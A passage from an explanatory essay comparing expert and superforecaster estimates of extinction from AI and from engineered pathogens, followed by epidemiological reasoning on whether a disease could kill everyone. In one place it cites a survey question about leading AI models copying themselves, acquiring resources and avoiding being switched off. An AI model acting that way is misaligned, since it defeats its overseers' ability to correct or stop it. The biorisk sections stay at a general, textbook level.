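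The biorisk specialists' 1% is the median of only seven responses to the later survey. The superforecasters' figure comes from 73 people but was less stable. Between the two surveys, their median probability of extinction from engineered pathogens fell roughly tenfold, while the specialists' rose slightly. The same changes appear among people who answered both surveys, so dropout didn't cause them.

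Participants in the main tournament also estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, within five years. The superforecasters said 4% and the biorisk specialists 10.25%. The superforecasters' probability falls by a factor of five from there to the catastrophe threshold of a tenth of humanity, and by another factor of eighty to extinction. The specialists' probability falls by a factor of about three at each step. The two groups therefore disagreed only moderately about whether a terrible engineered pandemic would happen, but far more about whether one could kill nearly everybody.

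The superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI or disease to cause a global catastrophe. They gave it a 4% chance, almost twice their figure for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 from any cause at 1%, while the median expert put it at 6%.

The organisers also asked participants how they would divide money and researchers among the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share in almost every version of the question. The exception was that superforecasters gave the most to nuclear war when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks. Hadshar suggests that participants saw AI as underfunded at the time. That would explain why people who thought nuclear war was more likely to cause a catastrophe still wanted to put the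 next $10,000 into AI.

### Surveys in 2025 and 2026

Since 2022, researchers have surveyed larger groups about narrower questions. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* surveyed 46 biosecurity and biology experts and 22 superforecasters about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The tournament's threshold for a global catastrophe was about 8,000 times as many deaths, so this estimate can't replace the older pathogen forecasts.

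The threshold is also the main difficulty with the largest recent survey of AI risks, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. Over three rounds, the experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk for the period to 2030 on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. An outcome was catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy.

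On that definition, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The mean estimate for "dangerous capabilities", such as skill at deception, cyberattack or weapons development, was 21.5%. These numbers are far higher than any in the tournament, but a million deaths is about 1/800 of the tournament's threshold, and a financial loss could count as a catastrophe without any deaths. The estimates are also means, which a few pessimists can pull upwards. The 24 probabilities can't be added together, because the risks overlap. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps to make a bioweapon could belong under either "dangerous capabilities" or "weapons and cyberattacks".

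The Delphi panel, unlike the tournament's forecasters, estimated the same risks with and without extra precautions. Even with what the researchers call pragmatic mitigations, the panel gave five of the 24 risks, including the two that cover bioweapons, more than a 10% chance of catastrophe. This is some evidence on how hard it is to protect against AI. But the panel gave no matching figures for pathogens made without AI, so the study can't show which danger is harder to prevent.

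The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel offers a better match for the tournament's AI question. It regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and forecasters, as well as members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) covers answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe on the tournament's scale under two scenarios. In the first, AI progresses slowly and is still no more than a capable assistant in 2030. In the second, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

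| By the end of | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the experts' median figures. The tournament's AI specialists, who weren't told to assume a particular rate of AI progress, gave 0.35%, 5% and 12% for the same three dates. The new panel is broader and may include fewer people who were already worried about AI, so the two sets of figures don't show that anyone changed their mind. But they also give no sign that four years of fast progress raised the typical expert's estimate above the old one.

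There is some reason to think the 2022 superforecasters' estimates would be higher now. In a survey after the tournament, they put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Without that assumption, their median was 0.225%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median superforecaster on the newer panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this to happen in 2047 if it happened at all. The two surveys define AGI differently, and the people surveyed aren't all the same. Still, anyone who kept the 2022 view of what AGI would do but adopted the 2026 view of when it would come would put the chance of extinction somewhere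 near 1%.

Panellists in the 2026 survey also estimated the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert said 15% by 2100, against 10% for AI alone. The five-point difference is not an upper limit on the risk from engineered disease, because subtracting medians doesn't give a reliable estimate of the remaining risk, which would also include nuclear war and natural pandemics. Some panellists also argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine, so their AI figure might already include engineered pandemics.

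The newer panels have no extinction forecast for engineered pathogens to compare with one for AI, so the 2022 tournament appears to be the most recent survey to cover both risks at the same thresholds and for the same date.

| Survey or author | Who answered | Question | AI | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, July 2008 | Conference participants, number not given | At least 1 million dead by 2100 | 10% | 30% |
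| | | At least 1 billion dead by 2100 | 5% | 10% |
| | | Extinction by 2100 | 5% | 2% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | The two authors | Extinction or permanent collapse within a century | 0–10% | 0.01% or 0.0001%, depending on the compiler |
| Ord, 2020 | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3.3% |
| Metaculus, about 2021 | Users of the website | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | 1.9% | 0.17% (biological risk) |
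| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 88 on AI, 73 on pathogens | Global catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.8% |
| | | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% |
| XPT specialists, 2022 | About 30 on AI, 7 on pathogens | Global catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 3% |
| | | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 1% |
| Biosecurity panel, 2025 | 46 experts (22 superforecasters also took part) | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, per year | Not asked | 0.3% (altered or not) |
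| MIT Delphi study, late 2025 | 272 AI experts | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion lost or comparable harm by 2030 | 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities" | No separate figure |
| Expert AI panel, May–June 2026 | AI experts | Global catastrophe by 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) | No separate figure |

### How far ahead is AI?

In the 2008 poll, the extinction estimate for AI was 2.5 times the one for engineered pathogens (5 ÷ 2). The ratio is 3 in Ord's numbers, although they concern existential catastrophe in general, and about 11 in the Metaculus figures. In the 2022 tournament, it was 3 for the specialists' medians and 38 for the superforecasters'. Including natural pathogens lowers the superforecasters' ratio to about 32 and leaves the specialists' almost unchanged.

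Not everyone who forecast AI risk in 2022 answered the later survey about pathogens, so a slightly fairer comparison uses only the AI forecasts of those who did. Hadshar gives their median AI forecasts as 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for AI specialists. These are 22.5 times the pathogen median for superforecasters and twice the pathogen median for specialists.

The superforecasters put AI further ahead of engineered pathogens than any other group did, even though their estimate of extinction from AI was about an eighth of the specialists'. AI leads by so much in their forecasts because they gave extinction from an engineered pathogen only a 1 in 10,000 chance, about a hundredth of the specialists' estimate.

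In percentage points, however, the groups disagreed more about AI. The gap was 2.62 points on AI and 0.99 on engineered pathogens, so the Forecasting Research Institute named AI as the subject on which they were furthest apart. Still, the uncertainty about how many times more dangerous AI is comes mainly from the pathogen estimates. If we replace the superforecasters' final pathogen estimate with their pre-tournament one, which was roughly ten times higher, and keep their AI estimate the same, AI goes from 38 times as dangerous as pathogens to about 4 times.

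The specialists' ratio compares AI specialists' estimate of AI risk with biorisk specialists' estimate of biological risk. People may choose a field because they think its danger is serious, which could inflate both estimates. The order of the two hazards doesn't seem to depend on this, since Williams reports that every group in the tournament, including experts from outside both fields, rated biological risk below AI.

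The dangers compared in these ratios also overlap. Tournament teams named bioweapons as one of the ways AI might cause extinction, so the AI figures include some deaths from disease. The pathogen figures may also include some risk from AI. The biorisk specialists expected fewer large bioweapon attacks by states and other groups than the superforecasters did, but saw more danger from pathogens overall. Williams suggests that the specialists may have been thinking of a pathogen released by an AI system.

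### How often would a catastrophe become extinction?

The other useful calculation is the extinction-to-catastrophe ratio, which bears on whether a hazard is more lethal once it has begun. For 2008 the nearest thing to a global catastrophe is a disaster with at least a billion deaths, then about 15% of the world's population. The ratios come out as follows:

| | AI | Engineered pathogens | Natural pathogens |
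|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | 5 ÷ 5 = 1.0 | 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 | 0.05 ÷ 5 = 0.01 |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38 ÷ 2.13 = 0.18 | 0.01 ÷ 0.8 = 0.013 | 0.0018 ÷ 1 = 0.002 |
| XPT specialists, 2022 | 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25 | 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33 | 0.01 ÷ 0.85 = 0.012 |

The top two rows fit the common idea that a pandemic would leave survivors and a hostile AI might not. In 2008 the ratio for AI is five times the ratio for engineered pandemics, and among the superforecasters it is about fourteen times. Engineered disease has a much higher ratio than natural disease in every row, so all these groups seem to have thought that deliberate design would make a pandemic harder to survive.

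In the specialists' row, by contrast, the medians imply that an engineered-pandemic catastrophe is slightly more likely than an AI catastrophe to end in extinction (0.33 versus 0.25). With only seven biorisk specialists, that difference means little, and a single changed answer might reverse it. Still, the specialist forecasts rank AI higher entirely because they give an AI catastrophe a higher probability. They don't support the claim that AI is more lethal once a catastrophe is under way, whereas the superforecasters' figures support both that claim and the claim that an AI catastrophe is more probable.

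These ratios also depend on the death toll used to define a catastrophe. If the 2008 poll's threshold were a million deaths, the ratio for AI would fall from 1.0 to 0.5 and the ratio for engineered pandemics from 0.2 to about 0.07.

None of these ratios is necessarily any respondent's own view of the chance that a catastrophe would become extinction. Each divides one group median by another, and the two medians can come from different people. Suppose three forecasters give these answers about some hazard:

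| | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction, given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4% | 4% | 1.0 |
| Ben | 10% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| Chloe | 20% | 10% | 0.5 |

The median for catastrophe is Ben's 10% and the median for extinction is Ana's 4%. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.4, but nobody in the group thinks a catastrophe would have a 40% chance of causing extinction. Ana thinks any such catastrophe would kill everyone, Ben thinks it almost certainly wouldn't, and Chloe thinks the chances are even. So the ratio of 1.0 for AI in 2008 doesn't show that the participants thought an AI disaster with a billion deaths was certain to kill everyone else. Sandberg and Bostrom plotted the individual answers, but on a separate chart for each question, so readers can't match a person's answer about a billion deaths with their answer about extinction.

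The sounder method is to calculate a ratio for each person and then take the median of those ratios. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for a different pair of questions in its 2026 survey, dividing each panellist's probability of an AI catastrophe by the same person's probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The median share for AI was 67% with rapid AI progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Dividing the group medians for rapid progress (10% by 15%) also gives 67%, so the shortcut isn't always misleading, but the individual answers are needed to tell when it is.

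## How far can those probabilities be trusted?

The forecasts for AI and engineered disease come mostly from small groups of volunteers, and nobody can yet check their answers. Several features of the surveys probably raised or lowered those answers. If a bias doubled both estimates, the AI estimate would still be higher by the same ratio, but a bias in only one of them could increase that ratio, reduce it or reverse the ranking.

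### Who took part

The tournament's organisers looked for experts in university departments, research labs, think tanks and organisations that work on existential risk, and through a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who worry about such risks. Williams reports that the organisers expected their biorisk experts to be more worried about catastrophe than, for example, people at a Global Health Security Conference. Six of the original fourteen biorisk experts worked on health security, while only one worked on synthetic biology and one on bioengineering, the fields closest to engineered pandemics.

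Selection may have worked in the other direction too. Karger told 80,000 Hours that the most alarmed experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters turned him down because they thought the experts were wrong and the exercise wouldn't be fun. If other sceptics stayed away for the same reasons, accurate forecasters as a group would give even lower figures than the superforecasters who took part.

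The organisers recruited AI specialists in much the same way, so selection probably raised both specialist estimates. It could easily have raised the pathogen estimate more, because only seven biorisk specialists answered the final survey, and two or three unusually worried people can move the median of seven answers. In that case, a representative sample of specialists would put AI further ahead than three to one. Nobody has surveyed such a sample, and the organisers said it wasn't clear how to define one.

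Some survey samples are far more self-selected than this. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the talk, the median probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was 70% afterwards. These respondents had chosen to attend and had just heard the case for the book's thesis.

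The tournament's experts and Ord agree that AI is the greater danger, but they may not have reached that view independently, since people in the same circles read the same books. Karger remembers an expert in the tournament who defended a forecast by citing Ord's *The Precipice*, and a superforecaster who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion.

### Debate about AI, none about pathogens

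The organisers kept extinction from pathogens out of the debates for safety reasons. Participants' initial forecasts for AI and pathogens are therefore fairer to compare in one respect, because nobody had yet debated either subject.

| Median probability of extinction by 2100 | AI | Engineered pathogens | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, start | 0.5% | about 0.1% | about 5 times |
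| Superforecasters, end | 0.38% | 0.01% | 38 times |
| Specialists, start | 6% | slightly under 1% | a little over 6 times |
| Specialists, end | 3% | 1% | 3 times |

At the start, the two groups roughly agreed on how much greater the risk from AI was than the risk from pathogens. They later diverged because the AI specialists halved their AI estimate while the superforecasters cut their pathogen estimate by a factor of ten. We can read people's reasoning about AI, but there are no written reasons for the much larger change on pathogens, so nobody can tell whether the superforecasters had learned something or were just giving another quick answer to a hard question. The starting figures are only first impressions, but all fourteen biorisk specialists contributed to them.

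A debate about pathogens could have moved the specialists' estimate either way. If that estimate had halved, as the AI estimate did, their ratio would have gone back to about six. But it might have risen if someone with relevant knowledge had convinced the others of a danger they hadn't considered, which is the sort of conversation the organisers wanted to avoid. Debate might also have exposed muddled answers, since Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their totals to their figures for particular routes.

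### Percentages, odds and lists

The organisers of one public experiment asked several hundred college graduates for percentages, and the median answers were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction from AI. Those are unsettlingly close to the experts' figures. *Public opinion about existential risk* gives the same median of 5% for extinction within a century, from a separate sample of 395 Americans, so the result looks repeatable.

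The organisers then went back to the same people, showed them ten examples of known probabilities, and this time asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The examples ranged from a coin toss (1 in 2) through death by lightning (1 in 300,000) to a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

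The experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. In a follow-up, the organisers removed the least likely examples from the list, and Karger told 80,000 Hours that several people chose the lowest number still on it. They may have meant only "as unlikely as anything you can show me". If so, 1 in 30 million is no better a record of their beliefs than 2% was.

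Two known habits help to explain the drop. People generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), so a person who thinks AI extinction is possible but very unlikely might be willing to write 1% but not 1 in 100. People also tend to overestimate the probability of rare events. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes an "end-of-scale effect", in which errors about tiny probabilities are mostly too high because nobody can guess below zero. This should inflate the smallest probabilities most. Pathogens have the lower extinction figure in nearly all these surveys, so correcting for the effect would put AI further ahead.

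AI's share of the total risk hardly changed between the two formats. Dividing the medians gives 40% with percentages (2 ÷ 5) and 50% with odds. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to rank hazards rather than estimate their absolute size, but the published results don't include the same test for engineered pathogens.

Karger said in 2024 that the institute hadn't yet tried the experiment on superforecasters or specialists. Both groups should be less suggestible, since many of them had settled opinions or long practice with probabilities. But the wording of a question can affect experts' answers too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, asked some questions as "by what year will this be 50% likely?" and others as "how likely is this within 25 years?" The two wordings produced inconsistent answers on every prediction question.

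Polls that ask the public to rank threats are just as sensitive to wording. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults and asked which threat was most likely to cause human extinction. YouGov asked other samples similar questions that year.

| What people were asked to do in 2023 | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the single most likely cause (Rethink Priorities) | 42% | 4% |
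| Pick up to three causes (YouGov) | 55% | 17% |
| Say whether each cause is at least "somewhat likely" to end the human race (YouGov) | 70% | 44% |

Polls can be cited to show that 4% of the public fears extinction from AI, or that 44% does. Nuclear war ranks first in all three polls, and in the last one AI ranked seventh of nine, behind asteroids. Open-ended questions don't settle the matter either. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* bases its headline figure on 300 people's written answers, some of them contradictory or not serious, and its author calls the method rough. AI's ranking below nuclear war also doesn't show how people would rank it against an engineered pandemic.

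### The record on short-run questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate and that both easily beat educated members of the public. But individual superforecasters and specialists did no better than the crude rules of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend.

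Those rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. If one forecaster gives such an event a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million, both look right when it doesn't happen. The extinction questions depend on telling these two probabilities apart, and the record so far barely tests that skill.

The forecasters' worst mistakes were about AI. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

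| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it turned out to be. They also expected carbon capture to be much further along, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

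People who were this wrong about AI's abilities may also have underestimated the danger. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, took part in the tournament and found that many colleagues dismissed recent progress as hype. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he guesses that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from disagreement about how powerful it would become. On Metaculus, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The superforecasters also gave a higher chance of extinction when told to assume AGI by 2070.

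The counterargument is that most participants already expected AGI by 2100. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, points out that they disagreed mainly about what would happen afterwards, and a mathematics score is little help in predicting that. When the institute went back to a few forecasters in May 2023, most didn't want to change their answers. The later accuracy study also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their estimates of any of the long-run risks.

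On balance, the superforecasters' underestimates of progress on AI benchmarks justify raising their AI risk estimate somewhat, since if advanced AI arrives earlier, there are more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong and less time to prepare. These errors don't show that the specialists' 3% was right, because the specialists were also surprised, though less so. A higher AI estimate would put the risk from AI further above that from engineered pandemics, unless more capable AI also makes engineered pandemics more likely.

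### Why months of argument changed so little

Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting contests suit this subject badly, because feedback comes slowly and near-term events that can stand in for distant ones are hard to find. The institute later ran a smaller study of why people disagree so much about AI, with 22 participants, some worried about AI and others sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%.

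Karger described four possible explanations to 80,000 Hours. The groups might not have understood each other's arguments, or might have expected different things in the next few years. They might instead have disagreed about the more distant future, or about how the world works in general, such as whether governments usually respond well to new dangers.

He rejected the idea that participants hadn't engaged with each other's arguments. They spent 50 to 100 hours on the study and by the end could largely follow the other side's reasoning, but they hardly changed their views. Differing expectations about the near term didn't explain much of the disagreement either. The researchers looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and asked each participant how the answer would change their view. Learning the answer to the best of these questions would be expected to narrow the 25-point gap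 by only about one percentage point.

One question was whether an independent body would find that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%. But they put the chance of such a finding at only about 1%, so they didn't expect to learn much from waiting.

The remaining explanations were differences in longer-run expectations and in general outlook, and Karger found significant evidence for both. The two groups nearly agreed on the probability that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically important fields by 2100 (88% for the worried group, 90% for the sceptics). Their estimates for a set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years were also close, at 40% and 30%. Karger concludes that much of the dispute is about timing. That may be right, but some of the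 agreement could come from the thousand-year question's broader definition of a bad outcome, which included disasters that kill half of humanity and leave the rest much worse off.

Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation for the original tournament. Because nobody was likely to be proved wrong soon, people may have looked mainly for evidence that supported what they already thought. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but ordinary ones about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

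In the tournament, people who thought one hazard was likely also tended to think the others were. This general pessimism mostly cancels out when one person compares two hazards, but not in the specialists' ratio, which combines answers from two different groups.

### Thorstad's case that the numbers are inflated

The philosopher David Thorstad goes further, arguing in "Exaggerating the Risks", a series on his blog *Reflective Altruism*, that published estimates of existential risk are far higher than their supporting arguments justify. He doesn't deny that an engineered pandemic could be terrible. But killing a great many people is much easier than killing nearly everyone or permanently ruining humanity's future, and he thinks writers such as Ord give too little evidence that a pathogen could cause either of these worse outcomes to justify a figure like 1 in 30.

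Thorstad is equally unconvinced about AI. In 2021 he reviewed a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. Thorstad put it at 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. In separate work he argues that AI systems trying to improve themselves would meet bottlenecks and diminishing returns, so we shouldn't expect the sudden leap in intelligence that some of the most frightening scenarios depend on.

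A very low probability needs as much support as a high one. To give Thorstad's figure of 1 in 5 million, one has to be nearly certain that at least one step in the argument fails, and it is hard to see where such certainty would come from on a question this new. An AI system might also be dangerous without any sudden leap. The superforecasters, who were not selected for worry about AI, gave a median 19,000 times higher than Thorstad's, though for a date thirty years later. That comparison is weaker than it looks because it relies on the percentage format. More than a tenth of the superforecasters gave figures below Thorstad's.

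On biology, the superforecasters are closer to him than to Ord. They put the chance of extinction at 0.01%, about 1/330 of Ord's figure for existential catastrophe. A defender of the higher estimates can answer that the strongest evidence is too dangerous to publish. That could be true, but outsiders would have to accept a number they can't examine, and defenders could give the same answer if the evidence were poor.

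If Thorstad is right about biology but wrong about AI, AI's lead over engineered pandemics grows. Engineered pandemics rank first in the reverse case, because his 0.00002% estimate for AI is 1/500 of the superforecasters' figure for engineered pathogens. The comparison mixes different people, dates and outcomes, so the exact ratio means little. But a careful person can still reach the opposite ranking by rejecting the arguments about AI and accepting a modest estimate for disease.

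### What survives

AI ranks above engineered pathogens as a cause of extinction in every group in the tournament, before and after the debates, and in the Oxford poll, the Metaculus figures and the estimates of Ord and Fodor. Engineered disease ranks above natural disease as a cause of extinction wherever a survey separates them. These orderings have held across different groups and dates. They are less secure than the number of surveys suggests, because the people involved overlap and read one another's work, and nobody has published the comparison with pathogens in the "1 in X" format.

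The size of AI's lead is unreliable, since in the tournament alone the probability given to AI is 3, 5, 6 or 38 times that given to engineered pandemics, depending on the group and the month. The claim that AI is more lethal once a catastrophe has begun is also unreliable, because the two groups' medians conflict. For smaller disasters, it is uncertain even which threat is more likely, since the Oxford participants thought engineered disease more likely than AI to kill a billion people.

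None of the percentages should be quoted as a measurement. Excluding answers of zero, the highest superforecaster estimate of extinction from AI was about 100 billion times the lowest, so the second decimal place in "0.38%" is meaningless. The biorisk specialists' 1% should always be quoted with its sample size. The same caution applies to the personal estimates of 10% or 20% that reached millions of people in September 2026, when an Anthropic researcher's resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Informed people made those estimates sincerely, but without an agreed method.

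*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* nevertheless treats the tournament as the "gold standard" on biological catastrophe, on the grounds that nothing better exists. Karger advises running any calculation twice, once with the superforecasters' numbers and once with the specialists', and trusting the answer only if it stays the same. *The Returns to Science* used each set of forecasts to assess whether faster scientific progress is worth the risk, and the results differed greatly.

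## Could genetic engineering end humanity?

An engineered pathogen could conceivably kill more people than any war or plague in history. Killing everyone would be much harder, because a disease needs living people to carry it and tends to run out of carriers before it reaches the last few million people. The debate about extinction is mostly over whether someone could design a pathogen that overcomes this limit. People have also attributed three other threats to genetic engineering: mirror-image bacteria, genes that spread through wild populations faster than ordinary inheritance allows, and inherited changes to humans.

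### Why disease seldom ends a species

Few other hazards have killed as many people as disease. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, put the toll of the 1918 influenza at more than 50 million. They also cite an estimate that the plague of Justinian killed over a tenth of the world's population in the sixth century, though humanity recovered from both pandemics.

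Other species usually survive their plagues too. McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, cite a review that attributed only 31 of 833 animal and plant extinctions to disease. They think the true share is higher, since investigators can rarely examine an extinct species, and disease often acts alongside hunting or habitat loss. Still, the simplest models give a good reason to expect a low number. In these models, infection spreads more easily where hosts live close together. As hosts die, the survivors meet less often and each sick animal infects fewer others. Below some density, the pathogen dies out while some hosts are still alive.

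This protection can fail if the pathogen can survive outside the vulnerable species. A fungus that attacks the skin of frogs persists in water and in frogs that tolerate it, so it keeps infecting a vulnerable species until none are left. McCallum and colleagues link it to more than 70 extinctions. Protection also fails if animals seek each other out even when few remain. Tasmanian devils pass on a contagious cancer by biting, mostly around mating, so the cancer may keep spreading as their numbers fall. A small population can also die out by chance. Two native species of rat on Christmas Island disappeared within about a decade of 1899, when black rats arrived carrying a parasite.

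*To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, a 2006 paper on the Tasmanian devils' cancer, found no known case of a pathogen with a single host species driving that host extinct. Unlike a rat species confined to one island, humans also number more than eight billion and live on every continent. A human disease that also survives in animals is more worrying, because a decline in human numbers wouldn't remove its source.

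### What a designer might change

Millett and Snyder-Beattie accept that no existing disease combines the worst levels of contagiousness, lethality, resistance to treatment and global reach, but each of these properties exists somewhere in nature. Some infections kill almost everyone who goes untreated, and others eventually infect more than 95% of a population. They fear that biotechnology might bring such properties together in one organism. Researchers have already made individual viruses more transmissible or more lethal in experiments with no hostile purpose.

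Natural selection tends to keep pathogens from being both very deadly and very transmissible. A pathogen that kills its host in a day gives that host little time to infect anyone, so strains that leave people well enough to move around for longer often spread further. Biologists call this a trade-off between virulence (the harm a pathogen does to its host) and transmission. There are many exceptions. A host's death does little to limit a pathogen's spread if people pass on the infection well before they fall ill, or if the pathogen can survive for a long time outside a host.

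The trade-off also concerns what evolves over many generations, so it doesn't reliably predict what somebody could build once. But after a release, selection would act on the engineered organism too, and milder variants might displace the original. Nobody can say in general whether this would happen soon enough to matter, since one wave of a fast-spreading disease could be over within a year or two.

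It is also unclear whether a designer could combine the traits, because a change that improves one property of an organism can easily damage another. Williams reports that some forecasters in the 2022 tournament doubted that anyone could engineer a sufficiently lethal and contagious virus, while others thought creating one would be easier than defending against it.

### How many people would one wave miss?

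Epidemiologists have a standard equation for the final size of an outbreak in which everybody starts out susceptible and people mix at random:

z = 1 − exp(−R0 · z)

Here z is the share of the population that has caught the disease by the time the outbreak ends. R0, the basic reproduction number, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. The expression exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

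The equation comes from counting the people who escape infection. If a share z of the population eventually catches the disease, and each infected person exposes R0 people chosen at random, then the average person is exposed R0 · z times. Because exposure is random, some people are exposed several times and others never, and the share who are never exposed is exp(−R0 · z). These are the people who never catch the disease, so 1 − z = exp(−R0 · z), which rearranges to the equation above.

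Because z appears on both sides, the equation is easiest to solve by guessing and then improving the guess. If R0 = 3, a first guess of z = 0.9 makes the right-hand side 1 − exp(−2.7), or about 0.933. Putting 0.933 back in gives 0.939, and after a few more rounds the answer settles at 0.9405. About 94% of people catch the disease, which leaves 6% uninfected, or nearly 500 million people in a world of 8.2 billion.

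| R0 | Share never infected | Number of people, out of 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.7 billion |
| 3 | 6% | 490 million |
| 5 | 0.7% | 57 million |
| 10 | 0.005% | 370,000 |

The outbreak stops because few susceptible people remain. With R0 = 3 and 6% of people still uninfected, each new case would infect about 0.18 others (3 × 0.06). If the disease killed half of those who caught it, 3.9 billion people would die and 4.3 billion would survive. If it killed everyone who caught it, the number of survivors would still be almost 100,000 times the tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000.

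Some of the model's assumptions are too pessimistic. They are that nobody has any immunity, that no vaccine or treatment arrives, that people don't change their behaviour as others die, and that any two people are equally likely to meet, however far apart they live. Contact in real populations is less even, which usually lets more people avoid infection.

In other ways it is too optimistic. It describes a single wave, so it ignores diseases that keep returning from animals and attackers who release a second pathogen. It also leaves out people who starve because farms and power stations have lost their workers. And for a disease that kills nearly everyone it infects, the 6% depends on survivors having fewer contacts as the population shrinks. If they had as many contacts as before, the protective threshold would vanish, as it may have for the devils, and an invariably fatal disease could in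 principle spread until nobody was left. Frightened people are unlikely to behave that way, but the 500 million is not a guaranteed minimum.

### Reaching the last survivors

Some of the people whom a wave missed would live in remote places. Remoteness alone is weak protection, since Millett and Snyder-Beattie note that the 1918 influenza reached virtually every human community. But a disease can reach a community without infecting everyone in it, and even one that infects 95% of people misses 410 million of the present population. The familiar infections that reach 95% of people have had generations to spread, whereas islanders who heard of a lethal new disease could turn ships away.

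The worst recorded population collapses happened when European diseases reached Native American peoples who had no immunity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite losses of 86% among the Massachusett and 98% among the Western Abenaki, and note that losses tended to be greatest when several diseases arrived together. A 98% loss worldwide would leave 164 million people. Tournament forecasters argued that travel has since exposed most of the world to the same diseases, so a similar collapse would now require a pathogen new to everyone. An engineered pathogen might meet that condition.

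Rare genetic resistance is another obstacle to extinction. If, for illustration, one person in 100,000 could survive an otherwise fatal infection, there would be about 82,000 potential survivors. They would be scattered and mostly strangers to each other, and whether they could find one another, feed themselves and raise children would depend more on social factors than medical ones. Medieval Europe offers some reassurance, since civilisation recovered after plague killed between a quarter and half of the people in the affected regions, but no society has had to recover from losing 99.999% of its people.

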